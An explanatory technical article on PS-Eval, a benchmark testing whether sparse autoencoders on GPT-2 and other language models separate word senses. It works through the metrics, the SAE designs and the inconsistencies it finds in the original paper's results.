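# PS-Eval: testing whether sparse autoencoders separate the senses of a word

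## Sparse autoencoders, their usual metrics and words with several meanings

PS-Eval (Poly-Semantic Evaluation) is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks that researchers train on a language model's internal activity to break it into parts a person can read. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*. It tests whether an SAE responds differently to one word used in two meanings, such as "space" in a sentence about astronauts and "space" in a sentence about teeth. The paper's main finding, on the language model GPT-2 small, is that SAE designs known to be more accurate for a given number of active units scored lower than the plain older design on F1, a combined measure of how well an SAE sorts same-meaning from different-meaning pairs. The SAEs did separate meanings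 in part. In one publicly released SAE for GPT-2 small, the most active unit stayed the same for 94% of the sentence pairs that share a meaning but only 62% of the pairs that don't.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, mostly words and pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has 12 layers, and its activation vectors have 768 entries. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the token "space" has a different vector after "outer" than after "parking".

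The obvious way to read such a vector is entry by entry. Researchers often call each entry a neuron, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word only for entries that the architecture makes special, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately.

Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things, so an observer can infer little about the input from seeing it active. A monosemantic neuron would respond to one thing.

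The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A feature is any property of the input that a model can use, such as "this text is Korean". If there are more features than neurons, some neurons have to serve several features, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows with a pigeonhole argument. Each feature can still have its own direction in activation space if the directions need not be exactly perpendicular. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. When directions are only almost perpendicular, activity along one registers faintly along the others. This interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any given token.

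Elhage and colleagues showed this in a toy network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if the directions have length 1, turning on one feature at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbour.

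This may not carry over to language models, and Elhage and colleagues themselves wrote that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues found when they trained models in which superposition could not occur. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours firing for two. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) adds a simpler case, in which the feature directions are merely rotated relative to the neurons. An SAE can in principle handle rotation, because the directions it learns need not line up with individual neurons.

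### What a sparse autoencoder computes

If every activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set, one can try to recover the set from many examples. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this task as sparse dictionary learning, an older problem in signal processing. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) write in *The Geometry of Concepts* that it works only if the model computes features, each feature is a single direction, the directions combine by addition, and few features are active at once.

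An SAE approximates the solution with two steps, an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Minegishi and colleagues:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, with $n$ entries. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns it into $M$ numbers, one for each latent (a unit of the SAE's hidden layer). $M$ is much larger than $n$, and $R = M/n$ is called the expansion ratio. Minegishi and colleagues use $R = 32$ by default, which gives 24,576 latents for GPT-2 small. The vectors $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned offsets, or biases. The activation function $\sigma$ determines which latents stay active, and $f(x)$ holds the resulting activation values, which are never negative. Each column $d_i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of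 one latent. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus the sum of every latent's direction multiplied by its activation.

Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of $x$ and $\hat{x}$. The second contains the L1 norm of $f(x)$, which is the sum of the latents' activation values, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that sum (0.05 by default in PS-Eval). Researchers also keep the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at a fixed length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all the activations and lengthening the columns to match, without setting any of them to zero.

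For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the latent is less specific, responding to a mixture of non-English languages.

### Accuracy against economy

Researchers usually judge an SAE by two metrics. Mean squared error (MSE) is the squared reconstruction error averaged over many tokens, and a lower MSE means a more faithful reconstruction. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser representation. Improving one tends to worsen the other.

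Some invented numbers show why. Take the activation vector (3, 4.2) and three latents with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and leave the biases out. The first two latents, at activations 3 and 4.2, rebuild the vector exactly, with L0 = 2. The third latent alone, at 5.16, gives (3.096, 4.128), a squared error of 0.0144 with L0 = 1. Which of the two is better depends on λ:

| | Squared error | L0 | Loss at λ = 0.005 | Loss at λ = 0.05 |
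|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second latents | 0 | 2 | 0.036 | 0.360 |
| Third latent alone | 0.0144 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.272 |

At the lower λ, the exact two-latent version has the lower loss, and at the higher λ, the sparser approximation does. Training SAEs with different values of λ therefore gives a curve of MSE against L0. The lowest MSE reachable at each L0 forms the fidelity-sparsity tradeoff, or MSE-L0 Pareto frontier, and one design improves on another when its curve is lower. A larger expansion ratio also tends to lower the curve.

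### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU

The plain design uses ReLU for σ, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A latent therefore stays active even if its encoder output is only slightly above zero, and the design relies on the L1 penalty to keep most latents inactive. L1 stands in for L0, which gradient descent can't minimise directly because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. But L1 also penalises the size of active latents, which pushes their values too low, an effect called shrinkage. In the example above, with λ = 0.05, the loss is lowest when the third latent is 5.135 instead of the accurate 5.16.

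Two designs from 2024 were meant to avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used TopK, an activation function from 2013 that keeps the *k* largest encoder outputs on each token and sets the rest to zero. The loss then needs no L1 term, and the experimenter sets L0 directly by choosing *k*. To check for shrinkage, they froze the set of active latents in trained SAEs and searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. For ReLU, these values were larger on average than the SAE's own, as expected from shrinkage, while TopK showed no such bias. On GPT-2 small with 32,768 latents, TopK also had a better fidelity-sparsity tradeoff than ReLU.

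JumpReLU gives each latent its own positive threshold θ. Outputs below θ become zero and outputs above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, motivated it with a latent whose encoder output is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. ReLU lets the low values through as false positives. Lowering the bias removes them but drags down the true values as well. Here are two tokens with four latents each, again with invented numbers:

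| | Token A: 2.0, 0.9, 0.1, −0.4 | Token B: 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| ReLU, biases lowered by 0.5 | 1.5, 0.4, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK, *k* = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

TopK activates two latents on token B whether or not both are useful, while the number of active latents under JumpReLU varies from token to token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the thresholds with an L0 penalty instead of L1. The L0 penalty has no usable gradient, so they substitute an artificial one near the threshold, a method called a straight-through estimator (STE). On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, their SAEs reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK SAEs at the same sparsity.

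### What the loss leaves out

None of these losses measures whether a latent has a single meaning. Suppose that in the three-latent example the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) represent two separate concepts that happen to occur together. At λ = 0.05, the loss is still lower for the single latent that combines them. Researchers hope that sparse and faithful SAE latents will also have one meaning each, and Minegishi and colleagues start from the observation that the tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction is only a substitute for that goal.

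Earlier work had also raised concerns about these metrics. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to guide their work and found none satisfactory. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct every possible vector perfectly by giving each its own latent, but would explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight SAE evaluations, call the sparsity-fidelity curve "necessary but not sufficient".

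Minegishi and colleagues object that existing tests for meaning depend on particular models or tasks and don't directly check whether latents are monosemantic. This is a fair criticism of tests built around one known circuit in GPT-2 small, but less so of the work by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who had five people read examples of the text that activated a latent and judge whether it was mostly monosemantic. TopK, JumpReLU and a third design called Gated scored about the same across 405 such ratings. PS-Eval adds control over the input by keeping the word fixed and changing only its meaning.

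### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

A word is *polysemous* if it has several meanings, as "space" does regardless of how GPT-2 represents it. A neuron or latent is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, which need not involve an ambiguous word. The neuron that responds to Korean text and HTTP requests is an example. A neuron or latent is *sense-blind* if it responds about equally to each sense of a word like "space".

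Researchers studied superposition in word meanings well before SAEs. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) examined older word embeddings, which assign each word the same vector in every context. They argued that the vector for "tie" is approximately a weighted sum of vectors for its senses (the garment, the drawn match, the act of fastening), with weights that depend on how often each sense occurs. Sparse coding with about 2,000 shared directions could separate these senses. A language model's activation vector for a word changes with the sentence, so the test for an SAE is whether the latents active on "space" change when the sense does.

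Minegishi and colleagues connect words to neurons with the premise, citing Li and colleagues, that "polysemantic activations may naturally result from the polysemous words". On this view, the activation vectors for "space" are a natural place to look for entangled meanings. An SAE that works should then assign the astronauts' "space" and the "space" between the teeth to different latents. With enough labelled pairs of sentences, one can count how often it does.

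## How PS-Eval scores a sparse autoencoder

PS-Eval uses 1,112 sentence pairs from Word-in-Context (WiC), a dataset that Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2018) built to test whether a system's representation of a word changes with the word's meaning. The sentences in each pair share a target word, and the pair is labelled "same" or "different" according to whether the word has the same meaning in both. PS-Eval uses 556 pairs with each label and scores a sparse autoencoder by whether its most active latent differs between the two sentences of a pair.

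### The sentence pairs

Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados collected example sentences from WordNet (a database that groups English words by sense), VerbNet (a similar resource for verbs) and Wiktionary. Two examples listed under the same sense of a word make a same-meaning pair, and two from different senses make a different-meaning pair. The labels come from how these sources divide words into senses, not from people judging each pair.

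WordNet divides word meanings very finely. It lists more than 40 senses for the verb "run", many of them close in meaning. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore dropped every pair whose two senses were direct neighbours in WordNet's graph or shared one of its 44 broad categories, such as "shape" or "substance".

Minegishi and colleagues then kept only pairs whose target word is a single token in GPT-2 small, so each sentence has one activation vector to compare. This skews the pairs towards common words, because GPT-2's tokeniser splits many rarer words into several tokens.

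### The prompt

Each sentence goes into a template, which Minegishi and colleagues write as "{context}. The {target word} means". The two "space" sentences become:

- The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether. The space means
- The space between his teeth. The space means

PS-Eval takes the activation vector at the second "space" in each prompt. The authors chose the template because it makes the right token easy to find, but it also makes the comparison cleaner. Both prompts have the same word in the same short phrase, so any difference between the two vectors comes from the content of the earlier sentence or from its length, since GPT-2 also encodes a token's position. The final "means" doesn't affect the vector because GPT-2 processes text from left to right.

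The drawback is that the model has to carry the sense over from the sentence to the added phrase. It may not always do this, especially by layer 4 of 12, where PS-Eval takes the vectors by default. If the two vectors barely differ, even an excellent SAE has little to separate. PS-Eval therefore measures the model and the SAE together, and a low score doesn't show which of them caused it.

### From top latents to scores

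PS-Eval runs the SAE on both vectors and finds the top latent for each, which is the latent with the highest activation value. It then checks whether the two top latents are the same, ignoring all other latents.

For the SAE that Minegishi and colleagues use as an illustration, the astronauts and the teeth have different top latents. The label is "different", so this is a correct result. PS-Eval also pairs the teeth with "They stopped at an open space in the jungle", under the label "same". There the correct result is a shared top latent. Every pair falls into one of four cells:

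| | Same-meaning pair | Different-meaning pair |
|---|---|---|
| Same top latent | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| Different top latents | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

"Positive" is only a convention for "same". The metrics are ratios of the four counts:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

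$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+TN+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs in which both uses of the word have the same top latent. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs in which the two uses have different top latents. Precision is the share of pairs with matching top latents that are same-meaning pairs.

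Because the two labels are equally common, all of this reduces to two match rates. Let $r$ be the share of same-meaning pairs whose top latents match (the recall), and $p$ the share of different-meaning pairs whose top latents match (one minus the specificity). Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{r-p}{2} \qquad\qquad F_1 = \frac{2r}{1+r+p}$$

Accuracy depends only on the gap between the two rates. F1 also depends on how high they are.

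### Scores with no sense separation at all

If an SAE has the same top latent on every prompt, both match rates are 1, so recall is 1, specificity is 0, accuracy is 0.5 and F1 is 0.667. An SAE whose top latents identify the target word but not its sense, with one latent for "space", another for "ball" and so on, would get the same scores, because the two sentences of a pair always share their target word.

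At the other extreme, if the top latent is random, matches almost never happen, so specificity is close to 1, recall and F1 are close to 0, and accuracy is again 0.5. Minegishi and colleagues calculate this case in an appendix, but they get the match probability wrong. They divide 1 by the number of ways to choose two different latents out of the default 24,576, which gives about 3 in a billion, but two different latents are by definition not a match. The correct probability is 1 in 24,576, the chance that the second prompt has the same top latent as the first. The correction makes no practical difference, since the expected number of matches among 556 same-meaning pairs is still only 0.02.

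This random SAE is also a somewhat artificial baseline. An untrained SAE with random weights would probably score closer to the constant case, because the two prompts in a pair have similar vectors at the target word, and similar vectors tend to share a top latent.

Minegishi and colleagues recommend looking at all the metrics together. They warn against using specificity alone, because the random SAE reaches its upper limit, and suggest accuracy or F1 as "safer options" for a single number. This is right for accuracy, since both trivial cases score 0.5, but only partly right for F1, which penalises an SAE whose top latents change at random but rewards one whose top latents never change. Raising both match rates by the same amount always raises F1, even though the SAE is no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart.

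Accuracy and F1 can rank two SAEs in opposite orders. In a hypothetical SAE with recall 0.6 and specificity 0.7, the top latents match in 60% of same-meaning pairs but only 30% of different-meaning pairs, so they clearly respond to something related to meaning. This SAE has higher accuracy than one whose top latent never changes (0.65 versus 0.5), but lower F1 (0.632 versus 0.667).

### Three published autoencoders

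Minegishi and colleagues also applied PS-Eval to three SAEs that other researchers had released. One was for GPT-2 small, one for Pythia 70M (a small open model made for research) and one for Gemma 2 2B. The two trivial cases are in the table for comparison:

| | Recall | Specificity | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layer 4 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
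| Pythia 70M, layer 4 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Top latent never changes | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Random top latent | ≈ 0 | ≈ 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | ≈ 0 |

The GPT-2 figures correspond to about 523 true positives, 33 false negatives, 345 false positives and 211 true negatives. An SAE whose top latent never changes would get every same-meaning pair right and every different-meaning pair wrong. This one gets 33 same-meaning pairs wrong and 211 different-meaning pairs right, so it does separate senses, though it misses most of the different-meaning pairs. The improvement is clearer in accuracy (0.66 against 0.50) than in F1 (0.73 against 0.67).

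The other two have a lower F1 than the constant case but slightly higher accuracy, so the lower F1 doesn't make them worse. Their F1 is lower because their top latents change often and almost regardless of meaning. For Pythia, the top latents match in 72% of same-meaning pairs and 68% of different-meaning pairs. For Gemma, they match in 74% and 70%. With 556 pairs of each kind, a gap of four points is about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

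In the paper's appendix, Minegishi and colleagues define a metric that would have avoided the confusion. It is the average of the original F1 and a second F1 that has "different" as the positive class. If the match rate is the same for both kinds of pair, this average can't exceed 0.5. The values calculated from the table are about 0.63 for GPT-2 and 0.50 for each of the others.

Minegishi and colleagues' comparison changes too many things at once to establish their conclusion that SAE settings need tuning for each model, though the conclusion may be true. The SAEs come from layers at different relative depths, and the Pythia SAE's download name suggests that it was trained on the output of attention (the part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens) instead of the layer's overall output. The single-token filter is also specific to GPT-2. Another model's tokeniser may split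 some of the words, making it unclear which piece to read. This probably affects few pairs, since common English words are single tokens in most vocabularies, but PS-Eval is strictly "model-independent", as Minegishi and colleagues describe it, only if one repeats the filtering for each model.

### How high a score could go

A perfect score would require agreeing with every WiC label, which even people don't do. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados gave four annotators 100 test pairs each, without dictionary definitions. Their accuracy averaged 80.0%, ranging from 79% to 82%, and two annotators who shared 50 pairs agreed on 80% of them. Accuracy was only 57% on a sample of the pairs that the pruning had removed, so the pruning helped.

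Some fine distinctions survived it. Both of these PS-Eval pairs have the label "different":

- *feast*: "We had a feast to celebrate the harvest." / "The Thanksgiving feast."
- *torrent*: "They endured a torrent of inquiries." / "A torrent of abuse."

PS-Eval counts the two uses of "feast" as different senses, so an SAE with the same top latent for both gets a false positive. This seems harsh. Yet PS-Eval counts a clearing in the jungle and a gap between the teeth as the same sense of "space".

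In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), who include both creators of WiC, argue that the task never specifies how fine the sense distinctions should be. They built a new set of 1,185 WiC-style pairs from WordNet, gave it to six open language models and had annotators examine 140 answers that disagreed with the labels. The annotators judged the model correct in 76 of them. They could see the model's reasoning, which may have swayed them, and the sample contained only supposed errors, so this doesn't mean that half the labels are wrong. With the kind of prompt used for these answers, the models disagreed with the labels about 30% of the time, so perhaps one answer in six was defensible but marked wrong. This roughly matches the 20% of cases in which WiC's annotators disagreed with its labels.

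So 0.8 is a more sensible ceiling for accuracy than 1.0, although nobody has measured human accuracy on PS-Eval's own subset. On that scale, the GPT-2 SAE's 0.66 is about halfway between chance and human performance. The SAE's top latent errs by merging senses, while Zhou and colleagues' prompted models split them too readily. On a second set, with 20 words and much coarser senses, those models recognised over 93% of the different-meaning pairs but at most 74% of the same-meaning ones on average, depending on the prompt.

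Chance may also be too low a baseline. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados tested a method that averages the vectors of each sentence's words and labels the pair "same" if the two averages are close enough. It doesn't specifically represent the target word's sense, yet it reached 58.7% on the WiC test set. Sentences that use a word in the same sense tend to be about similar things. An SAE whose top latent depended on the topic of the preceding sentence could therefore score above 0.5 without representing word senses, and PS-Eval has no baseline for this. The best system in the original WiC tests, the language model BERT-large, reached 65.5% with a tuned cutoff on the distance between two word vectors. That is close to the GPT-2 SAE's 66%, though on a different selection of pairs.

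### What the top latent can miss

Suppose an SAE has one latent for the word "space" in any sense, a second for outer space and a third for gaps. Their activations are 9, 6 and 0 on the astronauts prompt, and 9, 0 and 6 on the teeth prompt. This SAE separates the two senses perfectly, as anyone could see from the full list of active latents. PS-Eval still records a false positive, because the general "space" latent has the highest activation on both prompts. Some of the 345 false positives for GPT-2 may be like this, but we can't tell how many from the scores.

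Conversely, a trivial difference in activations can make a same-meaning pair a false negative. This happens if two latents both respond to the outer-space sense, with activations of 5.1 and 5.0 on one prompt and 5.0 and 5.1 on the other.

Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top latent may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning, and suggest similarity measures over all the latents as future work. They calculated one such measure, the cosine distance between the two full lists of activations, but only for different-meaning pairs. Without same-meaning pairs for comparison, a large distance could come from differences between the sentences other than the word's meaning.

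Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, object that PS-Eval and similar tests mainly check whether units are active for a concept and ignore how strongly. Their alternative compares the whole distribution of a unit's activation values across concepts. For $k$ concepts with activation distributions $f_1, \dots, f_k$ and their average $M$, the score of one unit is

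$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If the unit responds identically to every concept, $M$ equals each $f_i$ and the score is 0. If the distributions never overlap, it is 1. In the "space" example, the general latent would score 0 and the other two would score 1, so the separation that PS-Eval misses would show up.

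On news topics with Gemma 2 2B, the score averaged over all units was 0.366 for the model's own neurons, 0.650 for an SAE with about 16,000 latents and 0.709 for one with about 65,000. The SAE scores may be inflated, because Fereidouni and colleagues give a unit the full score of 1 whenever all its activations come from a single concept. A latent that is active on only one token in the whole dataset therefore scores 1, and SAEs have many rarely active latents.

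Estimating the distributions for this score also requires many examples of each concept, which are easy to find for news topics but hard for word senses. WiC's development and test sets contain at most three pairs for any one word, so using this method on PS-Eval's words would require collecting far more sentences for each sense.

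## Whether a better fidelity-sparsity tradeoff separates senses better

Minegishi and colleagues trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 small to find out which design choices raise the PS-Eval score. The plain ReLU design had the highest F1, and they conclude from this that a better fidelity-sparsity tradeoff doesn't necessarily produce latents with one meaning each. The conclusion is probably right, but this experiment is weak evidence for it because the SAEs differ widely in L0 and the paper gives no MSE for the TopK and JumpReLU ones.

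### The training setup

With the default settings (ReLU, λ = 0.05, expansion ratio 32, layer 4), the SAE is trained for 200,000 steps with a batch size of 8,192. An extra loss called Ghost Grads trains latents that have been inactive for many tokens (typically 10 million) to reconstruct what the rest of the SAE misses. PS-Eval scores were higher with Ghost Grads than without.

Researchers normally train SAEs on a large general corpus, but the default here is to train them on WiC, the source of the test pairs. Training doesn't use the labels, so the answers don't leak. Still, if a batch is 8,192 activation vectors, training uses about 1.6 billion vectors, so the same short sentences must appear many times.

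Minegishi and colleagues also trained SAEs on RedPajama, an open collection of general text. Recall was higher and precision lower at all three widths they tried, which means that top latents matched more often in both kinds of pair. Some of the sense separation in the default SAEs may therefore depend on their specialised training text, and a ranking of designs on WiC text may not hold for SAEs trained in the usual way.

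Some pressure towards sparsity seems to help. An SAE with a sparsity penalty of λ = 0.1 beat one with no penalty on accuracy, F1, precision and recall, most clearly on recall.

### Wider autoencoders

Accuracy mostly rises with the number of latents:

| Expansion ratio | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
| Accuracy, layer 4 | 0.600 | 0.633 | 0.659 | 0.667 | 0.658 |
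| Accuracy, layer 6 | 0.498 | 0.620 | 0.637 | 0.655 | 0.669 |

More latents also improve the fidelity-sparsity tradeoff, so in this case a better tradeoff accompanies better separation of senses. Minegishi and colleagues report that accuracy levels off at a ratio of about 64, but the evidence for this is weak. At layer 4, the drop from 64 to 128 is ten pairs out of 1,112, less than one standard error, and at layer 6 accuracy is still rising at 128.

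### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

For the main comparison, Minegishi and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with three values of *k* and JumpReLU SAEs with two starting values for the trainable threshold θ. They report F1 and recall for each SAE but not specificity, which one can work out. If $r$ is the recall, then with equal numbers of both kinds of pair

$$\text{specificity} = 2 + r - \frac{2r}{F_1}$$

The last two columns for layer 4 come from this calculation:

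| | L0 | F1 | Recall | Specificity (derived) | Accuracy (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 | 0.762 | 0.903 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU, θ from 0.001 | 729 | 0.667 | 0.995 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.50 |
| JumpReLU, θ from 0.0001 | 831 | 0.659 | 0.980 | ≤ 0.01 | 0.49 |
| TopK, *k* = 384 | 383 | 0.655 | 0.620 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| TopK, *k* = 192 | 190 | 0.617 | 0.754 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| TopK, *k* = 96 | ≤ 96 | 0.649 | 0.881 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

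The JumpReLU SAEs show no sense separation. Their top latents match in about 99% of both same-meaning and different-meaning pairs, so they score the same as an SAE whose top latent never changes. The TopK SAE with *k* = 384 does separate senses, since its top latent changes in 73% of different-meaning pairs and 38% of same-meaning pairs. Yet its F1 is lower than that of either JumpReLU SAE, because frequent matches raise F1.

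Minegishi and colleagues rank ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third. Accuracy at layer 4 also puts ReLU first, but with TopK ahead of JumpReLU. ReLU leads at layer 6 too, with an F1 of 0.751 against 0.60 to 0.63 for the others. The derived specificity at layer 6 is 0.65 for ReLU and 0.34 for TopK with *k* = 384.

### Unmatched sparsity and inconsistent figures

The SAEs in this comparison aren't equally sparse, and sparsity affects accuracy. At layer 4, reducing *k* from 384 to 96 lowers TopK's accuracy by 15 points, while the gap between ReLU and TopK with *k* = 384 is less than 5 points. A fair test would set *k* near 531 or train a sparser ReLU SAE. At layer 6, TopK has an accuracy of about 0.5 at every *k*, so sparsity is a less likely explanation for ReLU's lead there.

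Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing designs at several L0 values between 20 and 200, because many evaluation scores depend strongly on L0. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs are far outside this range. One JumpReLU SAE averages 831 active latents per token, more than the 768 entries in the vector it reconstructs. Without MSE figures, we can't tell whether these TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had a better fidelity-sparsity tradeoff than the ReLU one. Minegishi and colleagues rely on the designs' reputation, which is based on other SAEs.

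Some of the reported numbers also contradict each other. An F1 of 0.762 requires an accuracy of at least 0.688, but the results by width give an accuracy of 0.659 for a layer-4 ReLU SAE with apparently the same settings. If 0.659 is right, TopK with *k* = 384 was slightly more accurate than ReLU. At layer 6, one JumpReLU SAE has a reported recall of 0.950 and an F1 of 0.620, but F1 can't be below 0.644 with that recall. A figure caption in the appendix ranks JumpReLU above both other designs on F1, precision and recall, but the tables and another caption put ReLU first on F1, so the first caption is probably left over from an earlier draft.

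### The cost of one concept per latent

There is also a theoretical case that the tradeoff can conflict with having one concept per latent. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) make it in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, where "rate" is L0 and "distortion" is MSE. In their toy model, each activation vector is the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are active, so the true concepts are known. They define the polysemanticity of an SAE with $m$ latents as

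$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1 - \max_{\ell}\, c_{i\ell}^2\Big)$$

where $c_{i\ell}$ is the cosine of the angle between the direction of latent $i$ and that of concept $\ell$. A latent that points along a single concept adds 0 to the sum. One that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$ with each and adds ½.

Their first theorem is that requiring a lower $P$ can never improve the best L0 available at a given MSE, or the best MSE at a given L0. This is true almost by definition, because any extra requirement leaves fewer SAEs to choose from. The theorem also allows for the requirement to worsen neither. The more informative result is that how much they worsen depends on how often concepts occur together.

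For example, suppose concepts A and B occur together on 30% of tokens and each occurs alone on 5%, while a third concept, C, occurs alone on 20%. The directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so missing one concept on a token costs a squared error of 1. With these invented numbers, three possible SAEs compare as follows:

| Latents | MSE | L0 | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for A, one for B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
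| One for A and B together, one for C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| One each for A, B and C | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |

With only two latents, merging A and B gives both a lower MSE and a lower L0 than keeping them apart. A third latent removes the error without merging, but L0 rises to 0.90. In both SAEs without merging, MSE and L0 add up to 0.90, the average number of active concepts per token. Mencattini and colleagues prove this for all such SAEs in their model, assuming that concepts are perpendicular and either fully on or off. They also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in six dimensions. The best available combinations of L0 and MSE got worse as the limit on polysemanticity became stricter.

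This argument supports the general claim that the tradeoff and monosemanticity can conflict, but it applies to both ReLU and TopK, so it doesn't explain why ReLU would do better. It also doesn't predict that SAEs will merge the senses of a word, because two senses of "space" rarely apply to the same token. The word "space" and the topic of astronomy do occur together. A latent that merges those two is polysemantic by the formula, but it would stay inactive when "space" means the gap between someone's teeth, so it would help an SAE's PS-Eval score.

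### SAEBench and doubts about its metrics

SAEBench gives stronger evidence than the PS-Eval comparison that the tradeoff is an unreliable guide to other qualities, because Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs at many L0 values. One design, Matryoshka, learns latents at several levels of detail at once. It reconstructs activations less faithfully than TopK at a given L0, yet it did best on five of the eight metrics, especially at L0 values from 40 to 200.

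The SAEBench results for ReLU mostly go against PS-Eval's ranking. Other designs outperformed ReLU on five of the eight metrics. It had the worst reconstruction, and every other design beat it on these four:

- Absorption, a fault in which a general latent (such as one for words starting with S) fails on some words because more specific latents take over.
- RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single fact in the model's predictions, such as the country Paris is in, without changing related facts.
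- Spurious correlation removal (SCR), which tests whether switching off a few latents removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), which tests whether switching off the latents for one class harms only the classifier for that class.

ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 scored best on one SAEBench metric, sparse probing with a single latent, which measures how well one latent can detect a labelled concept. This is the SAEBench metric most similar to PS-Eval, which also tests one latent at a time, and the ReLU SAE of Minegishi and colleagues has an L0 of 531. ReLU may therefore have an advantage at high L0 when latents are tested one at a time.

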